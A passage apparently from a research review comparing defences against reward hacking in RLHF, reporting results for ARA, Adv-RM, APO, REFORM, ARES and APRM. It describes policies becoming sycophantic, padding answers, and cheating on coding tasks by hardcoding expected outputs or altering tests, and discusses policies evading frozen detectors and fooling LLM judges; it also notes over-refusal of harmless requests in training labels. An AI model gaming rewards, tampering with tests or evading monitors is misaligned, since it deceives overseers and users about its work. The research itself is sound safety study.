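Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of reward hacking. For sycophancy, they measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. For length, they measured the average length of responses and their overlap with reference texts (ROUGE-L). In the programming tasks, the policy could see some of the test cases, so it could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its code or by altering the tests. They used GPT-4 to judge which solutions cheated and hidden tests to check whether the code worked.

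These are the results for Llama-2-7B, averaged over three random seeds:

| Measure | SFT model | PPO | PPO with a KL penalty | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 36.2 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 38.4 |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Average length (tokens) | 148 | 347 | 268 | 162 |
| ROUGE-L | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Solutions that cheat (%) | 4.2 | 61.3 | 48.5 | 19.6 |
| Hidden tests passed at first attempt (%) | 28.5 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

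Plain PPO doubled the sycophancy rate and more than doubled response length. ARA kept both near the SFT model's level without losing the gain in helpfulness. The KL penalty alone also reduced all three kinds of hacking, but the policy became less helpful and its code passed fewer hidden tests. Since ARA includes a KL penalty too, the fourth column is a fairer comparison than plain PPO.

ARA performed worst on programming, where almost a fifth of its solutions still cheated, nearly five times the SFT model's rate. It beat plain PPO on the hidden tests by only 1.6 points.

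Results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Sycophancy was 67.6% after PPO and 36.4% after ARA, and the share of solutions that cheated was 56.9% after PPO and 18.4% after ARA. Beigi and colleagues also compared ARA with other defences, including ensembles, Adv-RM and retraining the reward model on the Hacker's data.

They also tracked true quality during training, using task-specific measures in place of a gold reward model. Under plain PPO, quality peaked at about step 1,000 for programming, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy, then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Under ARA, quality and the reward model's score stayed much closer together throughout training.

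### Whether an Auditor works on other kinds of exploit

Reward hacking in one task can spread to others. Training a Hacker only on programming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded agreeing with users. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on programming from 4.2% to 28.3%. On their own tasks, both Hackers had exactly the same hacking rates as the plain PPO policies (72.4% and 61.3%), so this experiment may have used policies trained without the evasion term.

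The Auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred less evenly between types. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits with an AUC of 0.77, almost as well as one trained on length, but its AUC for programming exploits was only 0.58, not far above chance. An Auditor trained on programming had an AUC of 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.59 for length. In a two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations, sycophantic and overlong responses occupied nearly the same region, so they may raise the score through the same internal features. Programming exploits formed a separate cluster nearby.

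Beigi and colleagues then used each Auditor to train policies on all three tasks. PPO with a KL penalty is a useful reference here:

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Solutions that cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty, no Auditor | 58.3 | 268 | 48.5 |
| Auditor trained on sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Auditor trained on length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Auditor trained on programming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
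| Auditor trained on all three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

The paper describes the transfer to and from programming as weaker but still meaningful, because all these rates are well below those of plain PPO. Compared with PPO with a KL penalty, most of that benefit disappears. The sycophancy and length Auditors did no better on programming than the KL penalty alone, and the programming Auditor helped only a little on the other two tasks. The penalties may have differed in strength, so this comparison is approximate.

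Transfer between sycophancy and length is much more convincing. An Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy to 42.1%, far below the 58.3% for the penalty alone. A single Auditor also handled all three problems almost as well as three specialised ones. But this required examples of all three, so a developer can't rely on the Auditor to catch a kind of exploit the Hacker never found.

### Could a stronger policy get past a frozen Auditor?

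The Auditor stays fixed during the second stage while the policy keeps changing. The policy is effectively training against two networks that can be wrong, the reward model and the Auditor. Training strongly rewards the policy for exploiting the Auditor's errors, since with $\gamma = 2$, a 1% increase in the Auditor's confidence is worth about as much as a 2% increase in the reward model's score.

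Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once a policy trained against it.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows how badly a frozen classifier can fail. The classifier learned to distinguish a stronger model's answers from the policy's using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The policy was trained to make its responses resemble the stronger model's. Because the classifier scored longer responses as more expert, the policy's average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the stronger model's answers averaged 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always rated the policy's responses as more expert than the stronger model's.

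That policy beat the original model in 58.1% of comparisons, not counting ties. When Wiliński and colleagues kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest responses, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. But when they removed length from the classifier's features, the frozen classifier did almost as well as the retrained one (83.7% against 84.6%). A frozen detector may therefore remain effective if the policy cannot easily manipulate the features the detector uses.

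ARA's Auditor is better prepared than that classifier was, because it was trained against a Hacker trained to evade it. But it has not been tested against a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find exploits that the Hacker missed.

Evidence on the effect of policy size is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of different sizes to write stories, using a fixed 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best quality near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. But when the judge gave only a verdict, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450. A larger reference model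 measured quality in both cases, so these results also depend on its judgment.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no such acceleration. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini checked their answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini credited some answers with meeting criteria that three stronger models judged unmet. The share of these false credits grew during training, at a similar rate for all three policy sizes.

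The most encouraging result for ARA comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar design to train Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Small classifiers supplied much of the reward by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could influence the classifiers only through the text it wrote. ARA's Auditor has the same protection because it reads the activations of a frozen reward model.

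Over 360 training steps, the policy's corrections kept improving according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy found it easier to learn to correct mistakes than to fool the classifiers, but add that this could change with more training. Their reward also required each correction to be readable and on topic, which ruled out some of the simplest ways to cheat.

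## How each scheme decides that a response is bad

All six schemes train on labels that people did not supply. The table lists what each scheme uses instead of a human label and one kind of response it would label wrongly.

| Scheme | Substitute for a human label | Assumption | Cost | Example of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model's very low score | When the two models disagree sharply, the target is the one in error | A second reward model, 32 A100-hours if trained for the purpose | A good answer in a style that the second model underrates |
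| APO | A reference answer to the same prompt | The reference is always better than the policy's answer | About 20,000 answers, mostly from GPT-4 | A correct answer paired with a stock refusal |
| REFORM | The generating model's training on original or swapped preferences | The model keeps its leaning while the reward model steers it | Two fine-tuned models, and 2,560 reward-model evaluations for a 512-token response | A garbled refusal of a harmless request, labelled as the better answer |
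| ARES | The instruction to write a harmful or safe reply, and an LLM judge for the policy's own answers | The model follows the instruction, and the judge recognises harm | 72 A100-hours for the whole search | A cautious answer that the judge mistakes for a harmful one |
| APRM | A program that compares a step with a written solution | A correct step is equivalent to the reference step | A step-by-step solution to every problem | A valid shortcut |
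| ARA | A direction in the reward model's activations | Good answers differ from the rejected one in the same way as the chosen one does | Access to the activations, and a human comparison for every prompt | A correct one-line answer where people had chosen a long explanation |

### Labels that share the reward model's biases

In Adv-RM's synthetic experiment, both reward models learned from the same comparisons. REFORM trains its generating models on the same comparisons as the target, and ARA also takes its preference direction from human comparisons. A bias in those comparisons can therefore affect both the label and the score.

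Suppose labellers usually preferred answers that flatter the user to answers that correct a mistake. Both of Adv-RM's reward models would score flattery highly, so the attacker would avoid it. REFORM's model for bad answers, trained on swapped labels, would tend to write honest corrections, and REFORM would label them as bad. In ARA, flattery would agree with the preference direction and look genuine. APRM's program, ARES's instructions and APO's reference answers don't depend on the labellers' comparisons, but they can be wrong in other ways.

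REFORM's published examples show how much its labels depend on the original pair. Pathmanathan and Huang checked each new response against the one it replaced, but that doesn't help when the original response was poor. In one example, a user asks how to obtain and use someone's personal data illegally. The dataset's chosen response recommends phishing and malware, and scored 3.38. REFORM's misspelled variant of the rejected response gives similar advice and scored 6.03. Labelling the variant as worse corrects the reward for misspelling, but it adds another pair in which a harmful answer is labelled as better.

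Another user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's chosen response suggests glitter or confetti, while the rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins. REFORM produced a garbled refusal that scored −3.56 and treated it as a good answer the reward model had underrated. The resulting pair would teach the reward model to prefer the refusal to the rejected response. Some people would agree with that label, but many pairs like it would favour refusals of harmless requests.

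ARES labels responses in two ways. The instruction determines the label of anything the Safety Mentor writes, while an LLM judge decides whether the policy's own answers are harmful. Liang and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because ARES uses the judge only for the search and trains the policy against the repaired reward model. But when the policy and the reward model both fail, the policy's answer becomes the rejected response in a training pair, so the judge's mistakes can still reach the reward model. The adaptive search may multiply these mistakes, since it reuses the ingredients that led to answers the judge rated harmful.

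The judge did well when Liang and colleagues tested it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from another developer, agreed with 98% of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 97% of its "unsafe" ones. The three security researchers had agreed with 96% of the "unsafe" verdicts. If they were right, about 40 in 1,000 "unsafe" labels would be wrong. These tests used fluent text and covered only judgments of whether it was harmful.

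APRM's program can also make the opposite mistake and label a false step as correct. It compares the numbers, names and operators in the original and new steps, and calculates their overlap as the number of items the steps share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The new step counts as wrong only if the overlap is between 0.5 and 0.95. If the attacker changes "The answer is 5" to "The answer is 6", the steps share none of these items, so the overlap is zero. Taken literally, the rule would label the false step as correct and penalize the attacker for writing it. Juneja and colleagues report that nearby thresholds gave similar results.

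ARA's rule has a weakness in how it measures excess reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, define it as

$$G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_w)}{|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)|}\right)$$

where $y_h$ is the Hacker's response, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the Hacker's response scores 0.90 and the chosen response 0.80. If the rejected response scored 0.60, $G$ is 0.5, but if it scored 0.79, $G$ is 10.

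The selection score is $G$ multiplied by one minus the agreement with the preference direction, so a good answer with a large $G$ can be picked as an exploit ahead of a real one. For example, a good answer with an agreement of 0.9 and a $G$ of 10 scores 1.0, while an exploit with an agreement of 0.1 and a $G$ of 0.5 scores 0.45. The rule is therefore least reliable on prompts where the reward model scored the two original responses almost equally.

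### Errors that two reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models overrate. These three invented responses are all bad, and the target scores each of them 2. With $\lambda = 10$ and the filter's cutoff at about 18, as in the earlier example, the second model's score decides what happens to them:

| Second model's score | Attacker's reward | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
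| −2 | 2 − 10 × (−2) = 22 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 − 10 × 0 = 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 − 10 × 2 = −18 | No |

The attacker's reward is 40 points lower for the error that both models make than for the one that only the target makes, so the attacker avoids shared errors even if they are common and easy to produce. The filter also discards errors that the second model only partly shares. If the target scores a response 2, the second model must score it below −1.6 for the response to pass the filter.

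With $\lambda = 1$, the shared error would earn 0 instead of −18, but most of the attacks would fail, as they did in the ablation. The large weight on the second model's score makes the labels trustworthy but hides errors that both models share.

How much this matters depends on how often reward models make the same mistakes. Results from Formenti and colleagues give a rough idea for ordinary responses. The average of their five preference models was wrong on about 9,100 comparisons. Only about 1,500 of those errors were in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, so checking only that tenth would have missed five errors in six. In the tenth where they disagreed least, the models made nearly the same wrong prediction about 300 times.

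Using judges from different developers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four such judges gave a policy higher and higher scores while it got worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels inherits the judge's blind spots. If the second reward model learned from the same judge as the target, both would have these blind spots, and their scores would not reveal them.

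The strangest errors seem to be specific to one model, since Adv-RM's attacks seldom transferred to others. Shared errors are more likely to involve things that labellers also tend to reward, such as length, lists and flattery. Adv-RM is therefore better suited to finding missing punctuation and random text than to finding persuasive but poor answers. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy to its reward models sharing the biases of their training data, but they didn't measure how often the models made the same errors.

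### What the judges' verdicts would mean for 1,000 pairs

Bukharin and colleagues used people and LLM judges to check the attacks on leading reward models, and for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward the verdicts differed widely. They didn't retrain that model. But suppose a developer added 1,000 of those attacks to the 6,766 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, with each attack labelled as the rejected response:

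| Judge | Attacks confirmed | Labels confirmed | Labels not confirmed | Unconfirmed labels as a share of all 7,766 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 830 | 170 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 710 | 290 | 3.7% |
| Llama 405B | 24% | 240 | 760 | 9.8% |

Small samples make these numbers uncertain. The human result is compatible with anything from about 730 to 930 confirmed labels.

An unconfirmed label isn't necessarily wrong. Attacks counted as failed when the judge preferred the attack, but also when it declared a tie or changed its verdict with the order of the two responses. The published rates don't separate these cases. If Llama 405B changed its choice with the order on 600 of the 760 pairs, only 160 of its verdicts would contradict the label.

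The difference matters for training. Suppose the reward model scores an attack one point above the ordinary response, which gives the ordinary response a 27% chance of being preferred. The gradient with respect to the gap is the difference between the label and this prediction:

| True comparison | Correct label | Correct push on the gap | Push from Adv-RM's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary response is better | 1 | +0.73 | +0.73 |
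| They are equally good | 0.5 | +0.23 | +0.73 |
| The attack is better | 0 | −0.27 | +0.73 |

If the two responses are equally good, Adv-RM's label at first makes the scores more accurate, because the attack's score was too high. Once the scores are equal, further training on the label makes them less accurate by continuing to lower the attack's score. If the attack is the better response, the label makes the scores less accurate from the start.

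The rule about order also makes Llama 405B's 24% hard to interpret, because a judge that guessed independently each time would choose the ordinary response in both orders 25% of the time. The 24% alone is therefore no evidence that Llama 405B noticed anything wrong with the attacks. But it confirmed only 1% and 3% of the two other kinds of attack on the same reward model, so it wasn't just guessing, and it probably noticed some of the bad responses. Where an attack hid random text in a long answer, Llama 405B may have given credit for the rest of the answer, while a person would have rejected it.

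### When LLM judges reward bad answers

Adv-RM's attacker never trained against the judges of its attacks, so any response that fooled a judge did so by accident. A judge's verdicts become much less reliable when they serve as the reward, because training then favors responses that fool the judge.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue everyday conversations as the real speaker had. A judge model of the same kind compared each generated reply with the real one and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for complete information. The average total rose to about 1.4 during training, and to about 1.8 when the trained model could reason before replying.

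Two people then compared generated replies with real ones without knowing which were which. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time but never preferred a reply from a model trained with the judge. The trained models' replies had become long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details. Letting the policy reason before replying made it better at exploiting the judge, and the probability the policy gave to what people had actually said fell much further than without reasoning.

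The judge failed even though it was given the real reply, so a good reference answer is not enough to prevent a policy from exploiting a judge. Agreement with human ratings before training is not enough either. Gandhi and colleagues also tried scoring style and intention, but dropped both because the judge's ratings agreed poorly with human ratings. The two criteria they kept had presumably agreed better, but the policy still exploited them.

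A 3-billion-parameter judge is weak, so this result doesn't show how a stronger one would do. The evidence on stronger judges is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three stronger models rejected some of the credit that GPT-4o-mini had given to a policy's medical answers, which suggests that stronger judges do better. In the ARA experiments, GPT-4 rated exploits much lower than genuine responses on average, though it separated them less well than the small Auditor did. But Llama 405B, which is about 50 times the size of Adv-RM's attacker, failed to confirm most of the human-confirmed attacks on the 70B model.

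The kind of fault probably affects a judge's accuracy as much as the judge's size does. LLM judges did well in ARES, where they looked for harmful advice in fluent text. They have more trouble when an answer has the expected form but is missing something. In an extreme case, the process reward model from Qwen gave full marks to a promise to solve the problem step by step. A developer who uses a judge to label attacks should therefore test it on attacks of the same kind, using human labels as the correct answers.

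### How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate

Some mistakes in automatic labels are arguably acceptable if the new pairs are few and the developer mixes them with human comparisons. Human labels are noisy too.

The most direct evidence for this comes from ARA. Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on negatives chosen in different ways, and then used each Auditor to train policies. These are some of the results, with the AUC averaged over the three kinds of exploit:

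| How the negatives were chosen | Auditor's AUC | Policy's sycophancy (%) | Solutions that cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule with shuffled preference directions | 0.66 | 44.1 | 34.0 |
| No filter | 0.74 | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Excess reward only | 0.78 | 38.1 | 21.7 |
| Checked with task-specific measures of quality | 0.80 | 37.2 | 19.8 |
| Full rule | 0.82 | 36.4 | 18.4 |

Removing the filter made the Auditor worse but still useful. Checking the negatives against true quality didn't improve on the full rule, even though the rule probably lets some good responses through as negatives. Choosing negatives by a corrupted rule did more harm than choosing them with no rule, which suggests that systematic labeling errors are worse than occasional ones.

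However, the unfiltered negatives may have contained few mistakes. Among the very high-scoring responses that Beigi and colleagues analyzed, 74 of 106 were exploits in the sycophancy setting, 109 of 119 in the length setting and 303 of 305 in the programming setting. If the Hacker's responses were similar, labeling them all as exploits would usually have been correct.

Beigi and colleagues also tested the Auditor on cases chosen to contradict its labelling rule, in which the exploits agreed with the preference direction and the genuine responses didn't. Its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while the AUC of an Auditor whose negatives had been chosen by the preference direction alone fell from 0.70 to 0.57. A model trained on imperfect labels can therefore be more accurate than the rule that produced them, at least when that rule uses more than the preference direction.

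An Auditor is a detector, though, and the evidence for retrained reward models is less direct. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives the clearest support for mixing in human data, since its reward model did little better than chance without the human comparisons. Cheng and colleagues also had to weight the human comparisons more heavily in the loss to avoid overfitting to the golden answers. REFORM's reward model likewise stayed accurate only when it trained on the original comparisons as well as the new pairs.

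Adv-RM's synthetic experiment doesn't show how many wrong labels a reward model could tolerate. About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best, and adding more made the policy worse. Wrong labels can't explain much of that decline, because the gold reward confirmed 99% of the attacks on training prompts.

The comparison with noisy human labels also ignores the direction of the errors. When people disagree about similar pairs, their labels point in both directions, and training averages them. An attack is always labeled "rejected", so if a scheme mistakes terse correct answers for attacks, each mistake trains the reward model to score terse answers lower.

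Only human comparisons that favour terse answers can counteract this. Suppose 100 adversarial pairs wrongly mark a terse answer as worse than a longer one, and the reward model can distinguish the responses only by length. If 300 human comparisons favour the terse answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a 300/400 = 75% chance of winning. If only 20 do, the chance is 20/120, or about 17%. The same 100 mistakes therefore reverse the model's preference only when few human comparisons cover that kind of answer. This is likely to be the case for attackers' mistakes, because attackers search for responses unlike the training data.

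People could label the attacks that go into training, a simple remedy that Pathmanathan and Huang mention but didn't use because of the cost. For a scheme like Adv-RM this would be fairly cheap. Three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would make 3,000 judgments, while the original comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference took roughly 20,000 or more. Human judgment is too expensive while an attacker is training, because the attacker needs a reward for every response it tries. But by the time the developer retrains the reward model, people only need to check the attacks that passed the filter.

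## How much reward models and trained policies improved

The papers that introduced these schemes all report gains, but on different measures. The figures below come from those papers, and the APRM figures are plain averages of the individual results in the APRM paper.

| Scheme | Models trained | Test | Gain | Loss elsewhere | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 8B reward model and policy | RewardBench; RLHF with human labels | 83.3 → 84.0; policy stays above its starting level for 2–3 times as many steps | RewardBench's Chat category, 97.2 → 96.1 | 448 A100-hours |
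| APO | 7B reward model and policy | Human comparisons; wins over the starting policy after DPO | 63.0 → 67.6%; 68.9 → 74.2% | Calibration error, 0.019 → 0.031 | About 20,000 reference answers |
| REFORM | 7B and 14B reward models, 7B policy | Ranking after superficial changes to responses | Robustness up 35–45% on average | Ordinary accuracy, 63.3 → 62.7% and 68.8 → 67.0% | Two fine-tuned models and a token-by-token search |
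| ARES | 4B reward model, 1.7B policy | RewardBench; safe answers on HarmBench, against general safety data | 94.8 → 95.5; 88 → 95% | General knowledge (MMLU), 61 → 56% | 72 A100-hours for the search |
| APRM | 8B process reward model | Solvers' accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, against ReST-MCTS | 73.0 → 75.3% | MATH500, 89.3 → 88.5% | 12 GPU-hours, and a written solution to every problem |
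| ARA | Auditor of 25–50M, 7–8B policies | Sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B, against PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 → 36.4% | None in helpfulness, 70.1 → 78.6 | Up to 576 A40-hours |

### Why the gains can't be ranked

Each test measures accuracy on ordinary pairs, resistance to attacks or policy quality, and one of these can change without the others. REFORM's reward models were more robust to superficial changes, but their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly. Adv-RM barely changed accuracy on ordinary pairs but made RLHF much more stable.

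Adv-RM and ARES each added 0.7 points on RewardBench, but ARES started with a much better reward model, so its gain closed about 13% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with about 4% for Adv-RM.

The same result can be a gain or a loss depending on the baseline. Liang and colleagues began with a Qwen model that scored 57% on MMLU. Ordinary RLHF for helpfulness lowered its score to 48%. Repairing the RLHF model with ARES raised the score to 56%, while repairing it with general safety data raised it to 61%. The ARES policy therefore scored 1 point below the original model, 8 points above the RLHF model and 5 points below the model repaired with general safety data.

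The processor hours aren't directly comparable either. ARES used much smaller models than Adv-RM, and ARA ran on A40 processors, which are slower than A100s. APO's main cost was text from GPT-4, which processor hours don't include.

### Does a higher benchmark score lead to better RLHF?

Benchmark accuracy may be an unreliable way to compare reward models without running RLHF on each one, because some errors harm the trained policy more than others. Suppose one reward model misranks 10% of the benchmark's pairs, all of them close calls between decent answers, and another misranks only 5%, but always because it overrates padding. The second model scores better, but its errors would do far more harm because a policy can learn to pad every answer.

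*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Another category checks that a reward model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another, such as "red" to "green" as a colour of the rainbow. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

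Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n sampling results, which makes sense because both use the reward model to choose among a few finished responses. For PPO, Malik and colleagues describe the scores only as a helpful signal. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best for training.

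Later evidence is less favourable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared several ways of measuring a reward model's accuracy with the improvement in policies trained on it. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was among the poor predictors and correlated negatively with improvement. Choosing the reward model by that score would have lost much of the possible improvement. The trends were similar with another set of prompts, with another reward model as the measure of true quality, and with a GPT model as judge.

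RewardBench 2 scores can miss major weaknesses in a reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first with 84.1%, but it also scored 800 pieces of optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

Other measures have predicted policy performance better. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated with RLHF results at 0.37, while a score that also took the reasons into account correlated at 0.95. Part of the difference may be because the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which is too narrow a range to predict much.

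*Reward Auditor* (2025), which is unrelated to ARA's Auditor, tested how reward models behave when their inputs are altered. Reward models at greater risk of failing produced policies that did worse under altered conditions, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This supports testing robustness as well as accuracy, but the strong correlation is less surprising because both the test and the outcome involved altered conditions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a specialized benchmark for judging answers by a user's personal preferences tracked policy performance better than general benchmarks did.

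A benchmark thus seems most useful when it resembles what the policy will have to do. The 0.7-point gains of Adv-RM and ARES are weak evidence about the policies trained on them, and REFORM's small losses are not a strong reason to expect worse policies, so the policies have to be compared directly.

### Adv-RM, retraining and an Auditor in one experiment

Beigi and colleagues made such a comparison when they tested ARA. They ran Adv-RM themselves, and also retrained a reward model on the responses from ARA's Hacker and used it for RLHF. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's answers beat the SFT model's, and the win rates shown are from the sycophancy experiment.

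| Measure | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | Adv-RM | Retrained on the Hacker's data | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Wins over the SFT model (%) | 62.3 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 71.8 |
| Average length (tokens) | 341 | 261 | 219 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Solutions that cheat (%) | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
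| Hidden tests passed (%) | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The comparison separates two possible sources of ARA's gains, its attacks and its detector. Adv-RM and the retrained reward model both put attacks into the training data, so they differ mainly in which attacks they used. The retrained reward model and ARA used attacks from the same Hacker, but ARA trained a detector on them.

Switching from Adv-RM's attacks to the Hacker's lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points and cheating by 4.1. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the Hacker finds more targeted exploits. However, helpfulness also fell by 2.4 points, and the policy won fewer comparisons with the SFT model. In all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, the Hacker's data again reduced reward hacking more than Adv-RM's did, but the policies were less useful and won less often. The Hacker's attacks may therefore not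 be better overall and may only have made the reward model stricter, perhaps because some of the responses labelled as exploits were good answers.

Adding the Auditor had a larger and clearer effect. Compared with retraining on the Hacker's data, it lowered sycophancy by another 6.7 points and cheating by 13.9, and raised helpfulness by 8.2. ARA beat retraining on both reward hacking and usefulness in all nine combinations.

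The Auditor and the retrained reward model are both frozen while the policy trains, and both score every response. So the contrast Beigi and colleagues use to explain this, that retraining is a one-time fix while the Auditor checks responses continuously, isn't quite right.

How strongly each method changes the reward may be a better explanation. The Bradley-Terry loss lowers an exploit's score until it is a few points below the better response's score, then has little further effect. The Auditor instead multiplies the reward. In a test on high-scoring responses, exploits kept 5% to 7% of their reward, while genuine answers kept 79% to 82%. The Auditor also leaves the original reward model unchanged, which may be why the policy remained helpful.

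ARA had some advantages that retraining may have lacked. Beigi and colleagues checked the Auditor's examples of good answers against measures of true quality, and they set the strength of its penalty separately for programming. The Hacker also trained to evade the Auditor, so its attacks were suited to improving the Auditor, but it never attacked the retrained reward model. A fairer test would train a new Hacker against each retrained reward model for several rounds, as Adv-RM does.

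### How far to trust a rival's results

The paper gives no settings for its Adv-RM run, although Adv-RM is sensitive to them. In Bukharin and colleagues' ablation, most of the attacks failed when the two reward models had equal weight. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time tuning it, so a competing method can perform poorly without anyone intending it.

The main results have no error bars, but some of them appear twice, which gives a rough idea of how much they vary. For ARA on Llama-2-7B, sycophancy is 39.1% in one table and 38.4% in another, and cheating is 21.8% and 19.6%. These differences are too small to cast doubt on ARA's lead over retraining, but they are about half as large as the difference in cheating between Adv-RM and retraining. That difference did have the same direction for every model.

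This run still supports Adv-RM to some extent, since Beigi and colleagues had no reason to favour it. Compared with PPO with a KL penalty, Adv-RM lowered sycophancy by 6.2 points and raised helpfulness by 2.7. It also won more comparisons with the SFT model than any other method except ARA in all nine combinations.

Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to single steps of mathematics, but their version did worse than a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning without a trained reward model. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the adaptation averaged 76.1% accuracy over the five benchmarks and the prompting method averaged 78.8%. With Gemma-3-27B, the averages were 59.9% and 77.8%. Juneja and colleagues also changed how Adv-RM filters its attacks, so this is more a test of their adaptation than of Adv-RM itself.

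In a less direct outside test of APO, Ma and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with GAD, a method that closely resembles APO, and found that GAD did slightly better.

### Cheaper ways to get similar gains

An attacker is worth using only if it improves on simpler methods enough to justify the extra compute. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, training an 8B reward model took 32 A100-hours, and two rounds of Adv-RM add 448 more. RRM uses no attacker but adds two to five times as many borrowed pairs as original ones, which would take another 64 to 160 A100-hours if training time grows in proportion to the data. An ensemble of three reward models adds 64 A100-hours of training and requires scoring every response three times during RLHF.

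On Llama-3.1-8B, Adv-RM beat the ensemble in Beigi and colleagues' comparison by 2.2 points on sycophancy and 5.9 on helpfulness. The comparison did not include RRM, Adv-RM's strongest competitor in the original experiments. Since RRM takes less compute and can be combined with Adv-RM, it makes sense for a developer to try RRM first.

When a flaw is known, a targeted fix may be enough. ODIN, for example, is a reward model designed to separate length from other aspects of answer quality. Policies trained with it wrote slightly shorter answers than policies trained with Adv-RM on all three models (192 tokens against 198 on Llama-3.1-8B), and on Llama-3.1-8B their answers overlapped slightly more with the reference texts. An attacker is more useful for flaws nobody has thought of, such as the high scores for missing punctuation.

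In mathematics, a solver can do almost as well judging its own steps as it does with APRM. Gemma-3-27B averaged 80.7% when it judged its own steps and 81.8% with APRM. The averages were close mostly because of one benchmark, where Gemma-3-27B scored 73.3% judging its own steps and 60.8% with APRM. It scored higher with APRM on the other four. The smaller Gemma-3-12B averaged only 45.3% when it judged its own steps, compared with 52.9% with APRM.

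REFORM added far fewer training pairs than RRM, but finding those pairs also takes computing. If every new response for the Anthropic dataset had 512 tokens, the search would need about 10.9 million reward-model evaluations, while RRM's extra pairs contain only about 600,000 responses. Each evaluation in the search can take very little computing if the software reuses its earlier calculations for the same text, so which method uses less computing depends on the implementation.

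The most obvious alternative to Adv-RM is to have people label the policy's latest responses. These labels would cover the policy's new behavior, including behavior that exploits errors two reward models share. They could also raise scores that are too low, whereas Adv-RM always labels the attacker's response as worse. The labeled responses would probably be more varied than Adv-RM's attacks.

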